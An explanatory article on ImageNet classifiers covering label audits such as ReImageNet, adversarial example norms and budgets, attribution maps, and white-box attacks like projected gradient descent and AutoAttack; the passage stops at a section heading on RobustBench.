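# How adversarial robustness and explanation methods are tested on ImageNet classifiers

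## ImageNet, adversarial examples and attribution maps

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Since 2012, a subset with 1,000 categories has been the standard test for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers have also used ImageNet to study two problems with classifiers. The first is that they fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures deliberately altered to cause an error without changing the true category. The second is that it is hard to find out why a classifier gave a particular answer. Researchers usually try to do this with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it supposedly contributed to the output.

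Researchers have used ImageNet models from the start to study both adversarial examples and attribution maps. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and tested their method for finding such examples on an ImageNet network, among others. In the same month, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) published maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* of the pixels that most affected another ImageNet network's output.

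### How ImageNet-1k came about

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes two datasets called ImageNet, the full database and ImageNet-1k. The full database follows WordNet, a dictionary-like resource that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms ("synsets") and arranges them from general to specific. By August 2014 the database held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. The organisers of an annual competition drew the much smaller ImageNet-1k from it, and the list of categories in ImageNet-1k has stayed the same since 2012. A "model trained on ImageNet" usually means a model trained on ImageNet-1k.

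*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset was built. The organisers chose 1,000 synsets, none of which is an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, and entered each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. Because an engine returns at most a thousand results, they also added words from the parent category to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then viewed the candidate pictures next to a definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, with the number of votes depending on the difficulty of the category. At least ten people judged a first sample from each synset, and their rate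 of agreement determined how many votes the remaining pictures needed. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes, while a picture of a cat might need fewer.

The ImageNet classification dataset has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so nearly everyone reports results on the validation set.

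*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) notes that the workers could only confirm or reject one proposed label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse therefore carries whichever of those labels was used in the search that found it. The organisers found 5 wrong labels in a sample of 1,500, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the labels in the validation set are wrong. It also reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k (the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring category matches the label) is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

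### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A typical ImageNet classifier takes in a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes 1,000 scores, one for each category, which researchers call logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits s into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

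If a classifier had only three categories and gave a photograph logits of 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench (another fish) and 1 for axolotl, the probability of goldfish would be 87%. Lowering the tench logit to 1 would raise that probability to 96%, even though the evidence for goldfish had not changed. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used logits to study a single category.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. Each number is the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues explain its use through a simpler model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Near any given picture, a weighted sum of this kind also approximates a deep network, with the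 gradient supplying the weights, though no single weighted sum approximates the network across all pictures. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the network's internal weights instead of the pixels.

An attacker reads the gradient as directions for altering the picture. A researcher who wants an explanation draws the same numbers as a map.

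### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Given a picture x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change r that minimises ‖r‖₂ while the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays within its legal range. No one can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it. On ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) records. They altered randomly chosen photographs, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich". The altered pictures look the same as the originals; the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

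The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's colour values up or down by the equivalent of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a later competition winner, from panda to gibbon.

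The ostrich and panda attacks use different measures of the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest individual change. Shifting every colour value in the 224 by 224 pixel panda image by 4/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Turning a single black pixel white in the original image instead gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but an ℓ2 norm of only about 1.7. The two norms therefore rank these changes in opposite order, and a classifier that withstands small changes in one norm may fail against small changes in the other.

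Experimenters fix a norm and a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow to an image. On ImageNet the budget is often 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The norm, the budget and a statement of what the attacker knows about the classifier make up the threat model. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right after a given attack, and it means little without a stated threat model.

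Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the intensity range, so a classifier should ignore changes below that size. Their explanation of why classifiers don't starts with a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n, so the total shift grows with the number of values even though each change is capped at ε. They argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work, and the success of an attack built on that assumption supports the idea.

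### Attribution maps and the fish

To make a map, Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the top category's logit with respect to the image, took its absolute value, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would move the logit most. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a more direct method, covering part of the picture and observing how the output changed.

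*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the results. Its attribution maps therefore show exactly how much each patch contributed, whereas maps for most networks are estimates. The patches that counted most towards the class "tench", a fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because many of the training images show anglers holding up their catch.

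### What a person can check

A large part of ImageNet's appeal for studying adversarial examples and attribution maps is that people can check the results without a laboratory or an expert. Most people know what a goldfish looks like, so they can tell whether an altered photograph still shows one and whether a heat map highlights the fish.

Checking the altered photograph helps establish whether an attack is valid. If the alteration has made the goldfish look like something else, or made it unrecognisable, the classifier's new answer is not a mistake. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found such cases in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked a strong classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and it got 2,629 of 10,000 pictures wrong. Three members of the team and the language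 model GPT-4 then tried to name what each of those 2,629 pictures showed, and on that basis the team ruled 727 invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. The team estimated that people's accuracy on the whole attacked set would be only about 90%, even if they recognised all the remaining pictures. Three judges from the research team provide limited evidence, and the figure does not carry over to ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and the usual budget is half as big. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how widespread the problem is on other benchmarks.

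Seeing that a heat map covers the object in a picture is weak evidence that the map shows what the classifier used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to image classifiers. A person who approves of a map because it covers the goldfish has measured only plausibility, since the classifier may have relied on the water.

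There is good reason to take the water seriously:

- *Background.* *Noise or Signal* (2020) pasted objects onto new backgrounds and compared accuracy when the background came from the right category with accuracy when it came from a random one. Mismatched backgrounds led classifiers into errors.
- *Water.* *TExplain* (2023), which uses a language model to put a classifier's internal features into words, got "water" as the main feature for a general fish category.
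- *Missing objects.* *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs of bird feeders without a hummingbird in sight, for which four different classifiers nonetheless gave the answer "hummingbird".

Human hands in a photograph may help a classifier recognize a tench without being necessary. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), pictures altered to look more like a tench to a classifier sometimes gained human fingers, and even faces. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a test on photographs from a web search, in which a model correctly classified 40 of 40 tench in people's hands and 39 of 40 tench in a net. Its accuracy dropped for tench under water. An attribution map of one photograph cannot show whether a classifier needs the hands or is only helped by them.

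Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure this. Researchers rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis on language models, calls it an open problem.

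### Where familiarity ends

Some ImageNet-1k classes are hard for people to tell apart. For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and dogs now make up more than a tenth of the data. The classes include both the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier. Few people could say whether an altered photograph of one still shows the right breed, or which part of the dog an attribution map should highlight.

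Russakovsky and colleagues measured how hard ImageNet images are for people to label. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with five guesses each, and missed the official label on 5.1% of them, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet. Another practised on only 100 and missed 12.0% of a smaller sample. Look-alike animals accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people for much longer. Their best labeller got more than 99% right on the 590 object categories, but people did worse on the 410 animal categories. For the hardest dogs, the team consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Even careful study is not enough to identify some images. Volkov and colleagues corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a near-identical snake, only after tracing the photograph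 to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### Smaller benchmarks

Many methods in both fields get their first trial on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Categories | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Example of an ℓ∞ budget | 0.25 | 8/255 (0.031) | 4/255 (0.016) |

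The MNIST budget comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who could make it large because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable. Researchers use small datasets mainly because they require less computation. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from pictures that are attacked anew throughout training, commonly uses a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that this makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Their best CIFAR-10 model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached a robust accuracy of 74%. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 picture. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten broad categories, none as specific as Norwich terrier, and its 32-pixel-wide photographs give a human judge little detail even before an attack.

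### Kinds of evidence

In a label audit, people re-examine the photographs and count how often the official label is wrong or incomplete. Attacks search for a change within the budget that makes a classifier err, and one success is enough to show that the weakness exists. After a defence is published, other researchers re-test it with attacks designed specifically against it. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack within a certain distance of a picture, including those nobody has thought of. To test attribution maps, experimenters delete the pixels that a map ranks highest, or set up cases where they already know what a correct map must show. Experiments with people test whether adversarial pictures also mislead human viewers, and whether explanations help people predict or correct a classifier. Researchers also use new photographs, physical objects and deployed systems to test how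 much of this holds outside the benchmark.

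## Audits of ImageNet's labels

Errors in ImageNet's validation labels affect every accuracy figure calculated from them. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole validation set for ReImageNet, published in August 2026, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the wrongly labelled photographs, 1,886 (3.8% of the set) show no object from any of the 1,000 categories, 2,763 show an object from one category other than the labelled one, and 1,387 show objects from several other categories. Many correct labels are also incomplete, since 33.3% of all photographs have more than one valid label.

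### How ReImageNet came about

The team trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists and dog enthusiasts. Unlike the original crowd workers, they first looked through all the pictures in a category and then wrote a definition to fit them. The dictionary definition of "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, covers spikes of grain, but nearly all the pictures in that category show corn. The annotators worked through groups of related categories, typically about seven per group, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind.

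The annotators drew boxes around the objects in each photograph and gave each box one or more labels. An object detector suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, listed the 20 most likely categories with example pictures. The annotators were free to ignore these suggestions. The boxes can also help in checking attribution maps.

At first the annotators had to label every visible object, but some objects were a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then had them label only objects that stand out at first sight. It also gave the same pictures to several annotators without telling them, and their disagreements revealed cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

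A second round of checking, still under way, now uses suggestions from multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text. An experiment in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) prompted this change. Annotators reviewed photographs where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, without knowing which answer came from the model. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

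Volkov and colleagues name several weaknesses in their work. All the annotators have a European background and had to read up on unfamiliar things such as the abaya, a robe worn by some Muslim women. None is a wildlife expert. A mistake in a category's entry in the shared table of definitions carries over to every picture of that category. The suggestions may also have nudged annotators towards current models' answers, which is a problem if the labels are then used to score such models.

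### Why earlier audits found different rates

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that 5.83% of the labels are wrong, half the ReImageNet figure. People checked only the photographs that an algorithm had flagged. The algorithm uses a classifier's probabilities to estimate how often each category is mistaken for each of the others, and so how many labels in the set are wrong. It then flags that number of photographs, starting with those where the given label's probability is furthest below that of the most probable alternative.

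The algorithm flagged 5,440 images as possibly mislabeled. For each image, five crowd workers chose between the given label, the algorithm's alternative, both and neither. The team counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it, which gave 2,916 errors. This method undercounts because workers did not review errors that the algorithm missed. However, the 2,916 include 597 photographs in which most workers saw both objects, and ReImageNet would treat the labels of these photographs as correct but incomplete.

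In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) covered more of the set. Their labels, known as ReaL, started from candidates proposed by six models. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it unchecked, which left 24,889 photographs for people to judge. Five crowd workers said whether each candidate was in the picture, and a statistical model weighted their answers by each worker's estimated reliability. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, because the workers often could not tell species apart. The process rejected every candidate for 3,163 photographs, or 6% of the set, leaving them without a label. ReImageNet has fewer photographs without a label, partly because its annotators could add objects that no model had proposed.

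*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the ReImageNet and ReaL labels, excluding photographs that the annotators were unsure about. It finds that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two audits agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of photographs, largely because both accept most labels. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one audit rejects, both reject only 3,008. The audits therefore establish the overall error rate much better than they establish whether any particular label is wrong.

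Unlike the two audits above, *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) used wildlife specialists. Its 20 annotators had at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged. They checked 13,450 photographs in 269 categories of wild animal and found 12.3% of the labels wrong. The error rate ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. Almost all of the 50 photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, show pet ferrets indoors. People who do not know the difference will tend to confirm that label, so asking five of them instead of one does not help.

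Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined only the 676 photographs, out of 20,000 validation photographs, that a strong classifier had apparently got wrong even after allowing for several labels per picture. A panel of five reviewed them all, once confirming a "taxi" by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up that city's cabs. In 298 cases (44%), they judged that the classifier was right, that the answer was unclear or that the label itself was faulty. That is far above 12% because the sample included only pictures where a good classifier disagreed with the labels, and such labels are more likely than usual to be wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel rated 41% of them as major, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

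### How accurate people are

Shankar and colleagues needed better labels before they could compare people with classifiers. Three reviewers judged 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 classifiers had made for about 40,000 photographs. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNet-V2, a later collection gathered by the same procedure. Of the validation photographs, 18.2% had more than one correct label.

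Five people then trained on other photographs, with immediate feedback and a 400-page guide to the categories, before labelling 1,000 photographs each from the validation set and ImageNet-V2. On the validation photographs they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best classifier in the comparison scored 95.5%, and ResNet-50, a widely used older network, scored 84.2%. On ImageNet-V2, each person's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of their validation score, whereas the classifiers lost at least five points.

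All five people who took the test were members of the research team. Three had seen the test photographs while reviewing the labels, though they then avoided the data for six months. The most accurate of the five had not seen the photographs before. All five also took part in a final review of the labels, so they had some say in which answers counted as correct. With 1,000 photographs, the margins of error of the best person and the best classifier overlap. The results show what motivated people can do after long training, and an untrained person would do worse, especially on the dogs.

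### What corrected labels do to scores

Once a photograph can have several labels, accuracy needs a new definition. Beyer and colleagues introduced a permissive rule, under which an answer is correct if it matches any of the photograph's valid labels. Volkov and colleagues also accept duplicate categories, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer". If pᵢ is the classifier's answer to photograph i, and Lᵢ is the set of acceptable labels, accuracy over n photographs is

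accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. They leave out photographs with no valid label. One validation photograph has a bride and groom in the foreground and the label "picket fence". Under the old rule "picket fence" is the only right answer, while the permissive rule also accepts "gown" and "groom".

When any valid label counts as correct, a classifier can score well without finding the main object. On photographs with several labels, EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, names a valid object 91% of the time but the largest one only 59% of the time. Volkov and colleagues also tested it on enlarged crops that each contain exactly one labelled object, and its accuracy fell from 91% on whole photographs to 78%.

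Corrected labels raise the scores of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 goes from 72.5% to 77.6%, and Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Supervised models, which were trained on ImageNet's own training labels, gain at most 1.2 points, and EVA-02 gains only 0.05 points.

The supervised models gain so little because their old scores already counted matches to wrong labels as correct. Kisel and colleagues report results for EVA-02 on 625 categories, using an earlier version of the new labels. The model scored 90.1% on the old labels and 90.0% on the new ones, but only 84.4% of its answers were right under both. These figures imply that, on the 2,972 photographs that had valid labels but the wrong original one, it gave that wrong label about 1,800 times. EVA-02 had never trained on these photographs, but it could still reproduce the errors because the same process labelled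 the training set and probably made the same kinds of mistake there. For example, a model trained on pictures of pet ferrets labelled as black-footed ferrets will repeat the error on new pictures.

Beyer and colleagues saw a similar effect in photographs with correct but incomplete labels. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked a valid label at random would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which of the valid labels ImageNet usually uses.

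Kisel and colleagues also found that the scores of multimodal models depend heavily on how the question is asked. On the original labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 category names, with any other answer counted as wrong. It scored 62% when it could answer freely and software matched its words to the nearest category. That difference is larger than any gain from correcting the labels. They report that corrected labels raise multimodal models' scores by up to 10.8 points, but part of this rise comes from counting any answer as correct for the 4.3% of photographs without a valid label.

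Correcting the labels has less effect on how classifiers rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that the models they tested kept the same ranking, though larger models did worse than smaller ones on the mislabelled photographs when scored against the corrected labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) classifies the errors of 962 models by cause. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors, yet models with higher top-1 accuracy also made fewer severe mistakes.

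Absolute accuracy is much less certain. On the same 20,000 photographs, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with Shankar and colleagues' labels and 91.2% with ReImageNet's. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter definitions may exclude labels that earlier reviewers accepted.

### Label errors in derived test sets

Researchers have built other test sets using ImageNet's categories, including ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions). Nobody has fully relabelled these three. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these sets with two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP 2, using only the pictures on which the models agreed.

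When the two models gave the same answer on an ImageNet-A picture, that answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. On validation photographs from the same 200 categories, their shared answer was wrong by ReImageNet's labels 2.6% of the time. If the models are no more likely to be wrong together on ImageNet-A, the difference of 12.2 points must come from bad labels. That would mean 433 of the 3,541 ImageNet-A pictures on which the models agree are mislabeled.

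| Test set | Images | Models agree | Shared answer contradicts label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet-1k | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 (5.6%) |

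The estimates are minimums because they don't count wrong labels on pictures where the two models disagree. They also depend on the models behaving the same way on both kinds of picture. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a classifier got them wrong. The two models may well make the same mistakes on these photographs, in which case the estimate of 433 is too high.

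Test sets built from failures can be expected to contain many wrong labels, because a classifier also "fails" when it is right and the label is wrong. In the validation set, Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the photographs that one ResNet-50 failed on, and on 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 supervised classifiers failed on. The effect also appears in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that the image-text model CLIP could not classify however they were cropped. About half of them come from the ImageNet validation set, and 32% of those have no correct label.

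ImageNet-A seems less affected by this, perhaps because its makers picked out clear photographs by hand after the automatic selection. A volunteer checked 200 of its pictures for Guo without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 and judged 10% of those mislabelled, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. This evidence is weak, since the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on the 60 undecided pictures, and in a separate check the volunteer missed 29% of labels known to be wrong.

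### What wrong labels do to robust accuracy

A photograph x with label y counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier f predicts y for x and for every altered version x + r that the attack tries.

One validation photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier". A classifier that predicts "suspension bridge" is marked wrong before the attack begins and gets no credit for keeping that prediction under attack. If a classifier predicts "pier" and an attack changes the prediction to "suspension bridge", the test counts the attack as successful, even though it corrected the prediction.

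Missing labels can only make a classifier look less robust. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a monitor on it, and the label is "desk". An attack that changes the answer to "monitor" counts as a success, although "monitor" is also correct. A fairer test would count an attack as successful only if f(x + r) falls outside the set of valid labels. When y belongs to that set, any attack that succeeds under this test also succeeds under the original one, so a photograph can move from failed to passed but not the other way.

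*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a classifier that got 750 of 1,000 validation photographs right before an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 536 afterwards, so the attack changed 214 right answers. If a third of those 214 photographs have another valid label, as in the validation set as a whole, that makes about 71. If the attack changed the classifier's answer to another valid label in all 71 cases, counting any valid label as correct would raise robust accuracy from 53.6% to 60.7%.

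But simply rescoring the old attacks this way would overstate the classifier's robustness, because those attacks were only meant to move its answer away from "desk". An attacker who knew that "monitor" was also acceptable would keep going, and would often find an answer that matches none of the valid labels. A proper test has to rerun the attacks with the full set of valid labels. It would also have to include the 250 photographs that were counted as wrong at the start, since some of the classifier's answers to them were right.

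It is unknown how often attacks change a classifier's answer to another valid label, but the new label is often plausible. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all got right, designed attacks on one classifier and tried them on the others. In 71% of the successful cases, the new answer was among the five categories ranked most likely for the unaltered photograph. Of the successful attacks on pictures from the dog family, 84.6% produced another member of that family, although it makes up only 13% of the categories. The team asks whether such a result should count as a success. Under the permissive rule it usually should, because a photograph of one dog rarely has two valid breed labels. The attacks were much stronger than usual, with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 38/255 in one of the two methods,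 so the percentages may differ at 4/255.

No one appears to have re-run attacks on ImageNet with corrected labels and published the robust accuracy. The closest result, from Guo, concerns difficult pictures instead of attacks. Guo used corrected labels to recalculate "effective robustness", how far a model's accuracy on a harder test set exceeds what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. For 22 image-text models on ImageNet-Hard, the average rose from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it. Many of the corrections came from two language models, which chose among answers that an image-text model had helped to propose. On the half of the test set that people had relabelled, the average rose from 12.5 points below the prediction to 8.4 points below.

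## Attacks with full access to the classifier

The standard tests of robust accuracy use a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and weights and can therefore compute gradients. Attackers without this access have a harder task, so a classifier that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands their attacks within that budget.

### The attacker's problem

Given a photograph x with label y, the attacker wants a change δ that makes the classifier f answer something other than y. Whether an answer is wrong is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so the attacker instead maximises a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse:

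maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Every colour value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. In the earlier example with logits of 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench and 1 for axolotl, goldfish has a probability of 87% and the loss is 0.14. If an attack lowers that probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.3.

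Goldfish leads tench by 2 in this example, and the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues shows how small changes can reverse that. If the lead is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights of average size 0.001, moving one value by 4/255 shifts it by only 0.000016. Moving all 150,528 in the harmful direction shifts it by

150,528 × 4/255 × 0.001 ≈ 2.4

and tench overtakes goldfish. With random directions, most of the small shifts would cancel. If all the weights had the same size, the total would typically be about 4/255 × 0.001 × √150,528, or 0.006, nearly 400 times less. A classifier can therefore ignore random noise of this strength and still fail when someone picks the directions on purpose.

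### Projected gradient descent

A deep network behaves like a weighted sum only close to a given picture, so the best directions change as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common white-box attack, recomputes them after every small step:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the picture through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
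3. Raise each value that has a positive gradient by a fixed step size α, and lower each value that has a negative gradient by the same amount.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, move it back to the limit. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong answer.

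As a formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y))]

Only the sign of the gradient matters here because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each colour value separately, so changing one value more doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker makes larger changes where the gradient is larger.

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), ran most of their tests with 20 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255. A colour value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can therefore end anywhere from 96 to 104. If its gradient stays positive for the first four steps, the value reaches 104, and the projection holds it there until the gradient changes sign and the value starts to fall.

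PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness. For example, 20 steps of size 0.1/255 cover only half of a 4/255 budget. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes the unreliability of PGD tests to their fixed step size and single loss function.

The gradient of the loss can become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier's logits are all multiplied by ten, so that those in the goldfish example become 50, 30 and 10. The order of the categories stays the same for every possible picture, so the classifier gives the same answers and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of goldfish is now 99.9999998%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits shrinks to around two billionths. In 16-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction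 to follow. Rounding may also explain why *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found attacks to be much stronger in 32-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard test for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

It begins with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. This version takes large steps at first and checks at intervals whether it is making progress. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which works well on many classifiers but can suffer from the scaling problem described above.

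AutoAttack therefore repeats the procedure with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. For a picture that the classifier gets right, with its three highest logits in the order z₁, z₂, z₃, this loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

The difference of logits ratio loss is −0.5 both for logits of 5, 3 and 1 and for logits of 50, 30 and 10, so inflating the logits no longer hides the gradient. In the ImageNet tests of Wang and colleagues, the attack that uses this loss also targets specific wrong categories, which gives it several ways to cause a misclassification.

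The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Because it moves toward the nearest boundary between categories instead of increasing a loss, it can find adversarial examples that both versions of PGD miss. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes to square areas of the picture and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses no gradients, which gives AutoAttack some chance against defences that mask their gradients.

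The four attacks run in sequence, each on the photographs that the earlier ones failed to break. A photograph counts as robust only if all four fail. Weak classifiers therefore take less computation to test. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that AutoAttack needed 2,794 passes through the network per photograph for an ImageNet classifier with 27.7% robust accuracy, and 5,347 for one with 53.9%.

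In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the choice of attack changed the measured robustness of two classifiers trained against PGD. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-101 was 46.5% accurate under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.2% accurate under AutoAttack. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the figures were 52.2% and 49.7%. Even a long run of PGD therefore overstated both classifiers' robustness by at least 2.5 percentage points.

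AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. It prints a warning if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since it should not do better than they do. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of a CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one.

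### How RobustBench tests ImageNet classifiers

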